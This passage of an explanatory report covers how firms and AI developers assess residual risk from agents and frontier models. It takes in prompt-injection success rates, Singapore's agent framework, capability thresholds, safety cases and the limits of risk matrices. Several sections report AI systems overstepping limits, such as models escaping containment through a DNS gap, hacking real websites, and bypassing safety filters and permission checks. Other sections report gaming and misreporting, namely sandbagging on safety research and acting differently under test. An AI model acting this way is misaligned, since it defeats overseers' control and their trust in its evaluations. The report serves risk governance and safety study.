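The method is more useful for choosing between controls on the same path. Karim and colleagues weakened one control at a time to see which mattered most. For the robot, the risk rose most when they weakened its detection of problems or its response to them. For the banking agent, weaker detection caused the largest increase, while weaker response and recovery made little difference. A bank could use a result like this to decide which control to improve first, after checking that the result holds over a longer period and with different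 inputs.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

For prompt injection, tests can replace some of the expert guesses. In the public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the most resistant model over the least resistant would have cut successful attacks by 94%, more than the invented filter does.

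The same model's resistance to attacks can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

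These figures also show that repeated attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' overall success rate would have passed 78.6% after only eight attempts. Some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, so the average success rate for a single attempt is a poor estimate of the risk for any particular task.

VentureBeat reported that attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a browser, the rate without safeguards was about 31%. In Karim and colleagues' terms, the coding safeguards had a K of 3.4, while those for Opus 4.6's graphical interface had a K of only 1.4 against attackers who could try 200 times. The models and settings differ, but both values are far below the K of 10 that a firm would assume if it expected a filter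 to stop 90% of attacks.

Newer models are much more resistant to attack. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of this kind.

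In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6's failure rate depended heavily on where the attack came from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. When the attack was hidden in material that the agent read, such as an email or web page, Sol failed 3.77% of the time and Luna, the most resistant version, failed 2.94% of the time.

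Some risk can remain even when no attack succeeds in a test. If attacks worked in 2% of scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its tests, not the chance of a breach in real use. To estimate that chance, a firm needs to know how many attacks its agent will face and how closely they resemble those in the test. It also needs to test its own agent, because an extra tool or a different filter can change the result.

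An agent can also bypass its controls. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with the checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Assessors who assume that an agent will always respect its controls leave this risk out of their estimates.

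### Singapore's national framework

IMDA published Singapore's framework for agents in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before building an agent, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It lists nine factors for assessing risk, the last two added in version 1.5.

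| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Uses only public information | Uses customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database | Changes a database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to outsiders |
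| External systems | Both | Uses a knowledge base run by trusted staff | Reads the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists the action points from a meeting | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The organisation built and runs the agent | A vendor reveals little about how the agent works |
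| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a fixed sequence | Several agents make decisions together |

IMDA gives the factors no scores or weights. Two assessors could agree on all nine and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent.

The framework is more specific about limiting what an agent can do. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and it should follow a set procedure where the task allows. The organisation should be able to take it offline and run risky work, such as code execution, in an isolated environment. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent, and users should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves.

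IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool rather than just tell the agent to avoid it. This also makes residual risk easier to estimate, because a block on payments above £100 works the same way against every attack, as long as the agent cannot change or bypass it. A filter has to recognise an attack, so its effectiveness depends on what attackers do next.

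One of IMDA's case studies shows how such limits work for payments. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent receives only reference codes, not salaries or bank details. It could still make a mistake within the ceiling, but the company knows the maximum that one payroll run can pay out.

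The framework leaves the decision on residual risk to each organisation, without setting an acceptance threshold or specifying who should make the decision.

### Who signs, and on what evidence

The people who build an agent should not be the only ones to accept its risks, for the same reason they should not choose their own relevance threshold. Fact Checker's team planned to review the tool's residual risks itself. That may be reasonable for an internal tool that only reads and reports, but not for a payment agent.

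IMDA's suggested division of work is a better starting point. Under it, senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and how it escalates problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set basic safeguards and try to break them. PwC Singapore has an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" there is accountable for responsible use of the system, a separate technology risk team helps assess it and advises on controls, and another team builds it.

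An owner of this kind is the natural person to sign, because they want the agent's benefits and will have to answer for the harm. They also have a reason to be optimistic, so the risk team should give its opinion in writing before they sign. The signatory also needs enough authority for the possible loss. A manager who can approve spending of £10,000 should not be able to accept a risk that could cost £100,000 a month, and that decision should go to someone more senior.

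The signatory needs to see the evidence behind the final score. The most useful evidence is a test of the agent as the firm will run it, with the same model, tools and permissions. The results should include how many attempts the attackers had and whether they knew about the defences, since both can greatly change the attackers' success rate. The signatory should also see which safeguards the scores depend on and what the agent could do if they all failed at once. Developers of the most capable models sometimes present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

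IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow repeatedly, in conditions close to real use. Such tests can be specific enough to give a signatory direct evidence about one residual risk. In one of IMDA's case studies, the property company City Developments Limited worried that its internal agent might reveal information to staff who had no right to see it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven accounts with different access rights, asked increasingly indirect questions about four areas of the business, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

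The firm also needs evidence that human approval works. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. As with the doctors who almost never overrode their system, quick approvals and few changes could mean either that reviewers are inattentive or that the proposals are good, so the firm should occasionally insert a false request and see whether the reviewer catches it. The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the filter, since an invoice convincing enough to pass the software may also convince a clerk.

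### When the remaining risk is too high

Khoo and colleagues call for further measures, "both technical and otherwise", if the residual risk is unacceptable. A firm can add controls, reduce the agent's access, start with a pilot or decide not to deploy the agent.

The purchasing agent shows how these options compare. Suppose the firm will accept expected losses of up to £5,000 a month and loses the full £100 deposit in each successful attack. The table gives the expected monthly loss under three assumptions about the two filters. In the last column, attackers have rewritten half of the pages to pass both filters, and the filters fail independently on the other half.

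| Option | Filters fail independently | Filters miss the same attacks | Attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with two filters | £2,000 | £20,000 | £101,000 |
| Add a check that stops half of the remaining attacks | £1,000 | £10,000 | £50,500 |
| Cut the deposit limit to £20 | £400 | £4,000 | £20,200 |
| Run a pilot with a tenth of the pages | £200 | £2,000 | £10,100 |
| Run the pilot with the £20 limit | £40 | £400 | £2,020 |
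| Remove the agent's power to pay | £0 | £0 | £0 |

With two filters alone, the loss is acceptable only if their failures are largely independent. Adding the extra check does not change this. Either the lower deposit limit or the pilot keeps the loss below £5,000 even if the filters miss the same attacks, and using both keeps it below £5,000 even if attackers adapt. The firm can therefore start a small pilot with a low limit before it knows how far the filters' failures overlap, and use the pilot to measure the overlap. It should be careful about applying the results beyond the pilot, because attackers have less reason to study a small system that pays out £20 at a time.

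Removing the agent's power to pay prevents this particular loss and may cause the firm little inconvenience if a person can pay the deposits. The agent could still recommend a fraudulent supplier or reveal confidential prices, and the firm would have to assess those risks separately.

According to IMDA, GovTech introduced its coding assistants in phases. It first offered them only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested a safer way to connect approved servers. It then began extending access to other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

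An organisation can also refuse to use an agent for part of a job. Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT support request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the solution. The agent is not used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems. Dayos plans to reconsider some of these after testing better safeguards in real use.

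## How do developers of the most capable models use capability thresholds?

Developers of the most capable models decide in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, test for it, and link stronger safeguards (their usual word for controls) to the result. They cannot rely on a small pilot, as the firm with the purchasing agent does when it counts fraudulent payments and adjusts its deposit limit, to find out whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, because one success would be a catastrophe.

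OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows the usual steps. OpenAI starts with a threat scenario, in which a model breaks into systems that are well defended today, and then sets a matching capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the threshold for this scenario, called Critical. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

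Developers then test whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company had preliminary evidence in August that Astra might do so. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI still had to judge the residual risk and decide whether to go ahead, and both steps depend more on opinion than the tests do.

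### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI prepares one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. According to the company, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because the standard that risk be "sufficiently minimized" is not numerical, two members of the group could read the same reports and disagree.

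OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages with different safeguards, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. During research, OpenAI isolates the model from the internet and monitors all its output because it cannot yet rely solely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) to prevent harm.

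In the second stage, staff use the model for everyday work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI now relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. After public release, OpenAI also looks for users who have misused the model. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

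An incident in July 2026 shows why developers need safeguards before release. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. It had also not yet rated any model Critical, so the framework's extra requirement for safeguards during development did not apply.

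### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused work twice over the next two months. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety rules.

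The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During a training task that involved searching, an agent had found a gap in the environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed.

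OpenAI used the pause to investigate and to block the route at two independent layers. It now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the order, but OpenAI also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

The August pause was partly a response to a capability threshold, and the September pause came after a safeguard failed. Both are good reasons to stop. An estimate of residual risk that depends on isolation is no longer valid once the model has escaped, even if its capabilities haven't changed.

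### Safety cases

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based" argument about risk.

A safety case typically starts with one main claim, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which claims depend on a test, which depend on an assumption, and what would follow if one were false. In September, for example, a claim that the training environment had no route to the internet would have depended on its DNS settings, which a reviewer could not have learned about from a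 likelihood score of 1.

The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI aspires to use them for AI but acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic's concern is that AI improving AI could make all the other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

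- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate would raise the yearly gain to 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, since twice the work does not always produce twice the progress.

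The July version also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Suppose those other sources declined, so that the yearly gain would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, and AI restored it to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before.

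Anthropic's own assessment changed within three months. In August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

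On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision rests on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Deciding whether the threshold has been met is now, in effect, a forecast, which tests of a single model cannot settle.

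Anthropic can continue development after crossing this threshold, except in certain situations. For example, it must delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company's plans for this level include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for signs of danger, and researching much stronger security. It must also have an outside expert review its risk report if the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need.

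### How Anthropic argues that the remaining risk is low

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it assesses the residual risk, which it calls absolute risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can continue.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, builds a long argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It breaks each part down in the same way:

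risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic estimates these terms in words. For example, it considers severe, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Each phrase can cover a wide range of probabilities. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, their estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

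In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula but sees no way to measure its terms. He also disputes the claim about safeguards, arguing that if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, the company would probably not have protected itself either.

Anthropic's reply depends mainly on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Several later claims depend on the first, and thezvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges they would fail if it were false. Claims that all rest on one piece of evidence add little to each other, just as a second web filter adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

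There are also signs that Anthropic can miss problems. According to thezvi, a test gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases the models hacked real websites. The company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

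The individual claims would imply a very low risk from misalignment, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty. The adjustment seems reasonable, and thezvi agrees with it. However, Anthropic is judging how much to distrust its own argument, and it wants to use the model.

Outside review provides some check on this. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

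### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets one for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first of Anthropic's two cases is similar but covers the entire research staff rather than any one team.

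When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. The safety case has to show how the company has reduced the risk to a "manageable" level. In 2025, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research levels. This is sensible because a model that automates research could cause most of its harm before any customer has access to it.

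| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | The model can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | The model can automate the work of any AI research team at Google |
| What crossing it triggers | Stronger safeguards during development as well as deployment | Planned security and monitoring measures; outside review of a heavily redacted risk report; delay in some situations | A safety case review before public release or large-scale internal use |
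| Standard for residual risk | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | A written assessment of absolute risk, weighed against the benefits | Risk reduced to a "manageable" level |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body within the company |

All three companies define dangerous abilities in much more detail than acceptable risk. In the GovTech framework's terms, their relevance thresholds are specific enough for readers to dispute, while senior staff mostly use their own judgement to set the acceptance threshold.

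### The promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies made firmer promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

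In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

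Critics objected to both the change and the way it came about. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his later review, he defended the original idea of an "if-then" commitment, under which a company agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability level. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, because companies under pressure to release a model will find reasons why a crossing should not count. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds to do so when a model is about to cross the threshold.

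Anthropic's argument is persuasive if its competitors are both close behind and careless, because a pause would then reduce its influence and might prevent little harm. The argument does not justify dropping a commitment in other circumstances. The policy partly reflects this, since Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. But Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition holds, and it expects to often lack the information to know.

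Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence against the view that Anthropic gave up its promise because it would never slow down. A binding commitment would also tell employees, customers and competitors in advance what would lead to a pause.

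### Absolute and marginal risk

The argument about competitors also affects how a developer judges residual risk. Absolute risk is all the risk that the developer's own model poses, while marginal risk is only what the model adds to the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

Suppose existing models create a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a new one would raise this to 1.1 in 100. The new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is only 1 in 1,000. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, withholding the new model would prevent little harm, and the public would lose its benefits. This is a good argument for judging models by marginal risk, as long as the comparison with existing models is accurate.

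But every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies each release a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, that risk doubles from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, even though each company passed the same test. Each release also raises the level of risk against which the next is compared. A company with weak safeguards can therefore make its rivals' weak safeguards look acceptable.

Anthropic considers both absolute and marginal risk. It has committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate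 oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

This is a useful safeguard, but the board and the trust oversee only one company. A limit on the total has to come from somebody with authority over all the developers. Anthropic itself thinks independent third parties should judge which safety arguments are adequate.

### Why a test can understate ability

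A threshold offers protection only if the developer notices when a model has crossed it. Although success on a test proves that a model has a capability, a model may fail only because the testers did not bring that capability out.

Developers' tests sometimes fail to bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its policy's update log that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Testing only single attempts can greatly understate what a model could do for an attacker who can recognise a working answer. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

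Tests can also become too easy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. The developer can then tell that a model has reached the top of the scale, but not how far its abilities extend beyond it.

Tests can also differ in how much improvement they show between models. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model called Model 2. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broad index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. A developer that looked only at the index would have missed the increase in the ability the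 threshold covers.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, and thezvi thinks it weakens the evidence more than Anthropic acknowledges. At worst, a model may deliberately do badly. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review found many cases of cheating. In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported that one of its newer models had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

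Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI therefore assesses how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. Developers can also set an early warning threshold below the real one, so that a model still gets a closer look if it tests somewhat below its true ability. The right margin between the two thresholds is hard to determine. Anthropic once aimed for a fixed margin but abandoned it in 2024 because the science of testing was not good enough to support a precise figure.

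### Setting tolerance as a probability

A developer could avoid vague phrases by stating its risk tolerance as a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider this more principled than a capability threshold, since risk is what people care about. But risk is harder to assess than capability, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

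Suppose a developer estimates that its model, with current safeguards, creates a 1 in 500 chance of a catastrophe each year. It would have to cut that risk twentyfold to meet a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but only twofold to meet a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The required cut depends as much on the estimate as on the tolerance, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

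| Estimated yearly risk | Cut needed for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 | Cut needed for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 200-fold | 20-fold |
| 1 in 500 | 20-fold | Twofold |
| 1 in 5,000 | Twofold | None |

No developer could confirm such figures by waiting. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. It has to build the estimate from smaller parts instead. The 1 in 500 might come from a 10% chance that a capable group tries to misuse the model in a given year, a 20% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that it then succeeds:

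0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If the developer can change only the safeguards, it must reduce the group's chance of getting past them from 20% to 1% for the stricter tolerance, or to 10% for the looser one. A security team can test whether the safeguards meet these targets, but the other two numbers, which affect the result just as much, are mostly guesswork.

Such a calculation is also unlikely to cover every scenario, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2025. This one, for example, leaves out misuse by an employee and harm that the model causes without an attacker. An estimate that omits possible causes of catastrophe will be too low, and its precision may make it look more complete than it is.

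These are good reasons not to let a formula approve a release, but weaker reasons for having no figure at all. If one executive thinks "low" means 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it means 1 in 100,000, the company should find that out before they approve a model together. Outsiders could also object to a stated tolerance more easily than to "sufficiently minimized".

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

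The European Union has included some of these steps in its rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

Developers that sign this chapter agree to define risk tiers for each systemic risk. They must base the tiers on model capabilities but may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the developer must define a new one. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can use another criterion but must justify it.

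The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because the Code makes no general exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful.

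In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

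The Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe or define the tiers itself. Two developers could both follow it while accepting very different levels of risk, as long as each justified its criteria and kept to them.

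## How consistent are the scores, and do they match real failures?

Leading developers write long arguments about a handful of models, but a firm with many agents usually relies on scores from 1 to 5, which are quick to assign and easy to compare with a threshold. These scores are useful only if competent assessors would give roughly the same ones and risks with higher scores cause more harm.

### What a grid of scores can hide

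A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood and impact scores. Organisations have used risk matrices in areas as different as terrorism and road building, but Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can give very different risks the same rating, and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

One problem is that scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, they show the order but not the size of the gaps. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplying them seems plausible once they are replaced with numbers.

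Multiplying likelihood and impact scores can misrank risks, as GovTech's impact scale shows. Each step on that scale represents a roughly tenfold increase in loss. If each step in likelihood were also tenfold, ranking risks by expected loss would require adding the two scores, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. A risk with scores of 5 and 1 would then be about as serious as one with two 3s, since both add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9.

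Since GovTech's likelihood scale has no percentages, suppose a score of 1 means a 1% chance in a year, 3 means 10% and 4 means 50%. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

| Loss | Chance in a year | Expected loss | Impact score | Likelihood score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 50% | $5,500 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| $90,000 | 10% | $9,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| $900,000 | 10% | $90,000 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
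| $5 million | 1% | $50,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Two of these risks have a product of 12, although one has an expected cost 16 times as large as the other. The product can also rank risks in the wrong order, because the $90,000 loss has a higher expected cost than the $11,000 loss but a lower product. A team that treats only products above 9, as Fact Checker's developers do, would spend money on the $11,000 loss but not on the $90,000 or $5 million losses.

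Keeping the two scores separate doesn't solve this. If a likelihood score of 2 means a 3% chance, GovTech's moderate rule doesn't require controls for a $900,000 loss at that likelihood, which has an expected cost of $27,000. The same rule requires controls for an $11,000 loss with a 10% chance, which has an expected cost of $1,100.

Frequent small losses, like those of an agent that makes the same minor mistake every week, cause a similar problem. Krisper gives the example of one machine that leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another that leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the first as a medium risk, because each leak is negligible, and the second as a high risk, even though the first loses more fuel.

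Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When severe hazards tend to be rare, matrices do worst and can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

One risk is clearly worse than another if it scores higher on both severity and likelihood. In the published scores for Researcher, the report-writing agent, 56% of the possible pairs among its 28 risks can be ranked this way, because its most severe risks are also its most likely. The payment agent has eight risks with invented scores, and only 2 of the 28 possible pairs (7%) can be ranked, because its worst events are rare. A grid that works well for an agent that reads and writes text can therefore work badly for one that handles money.

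### The case for rough scores

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* rejects the usual defence of rough rankings, which is that they are simple and transparent and need little data, so people are more likely to use them in a crisis. The point about data is strong for agents. Most organisations have seen few serious failures, so a percentage could make a guess look more reliable than it is.

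Krisper would replace the grid with estimated ranges. The assessor might estimate a 0.1% to 5% chance of a theft each year, and a cost of $1 million to $10 million if it happens. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculates the chance of losing more than any given amount. This gets the arithmetic right, though the inputs are still guesses. It also shows the assessor's uncertainty, which a likelihood score of 1 would hide.

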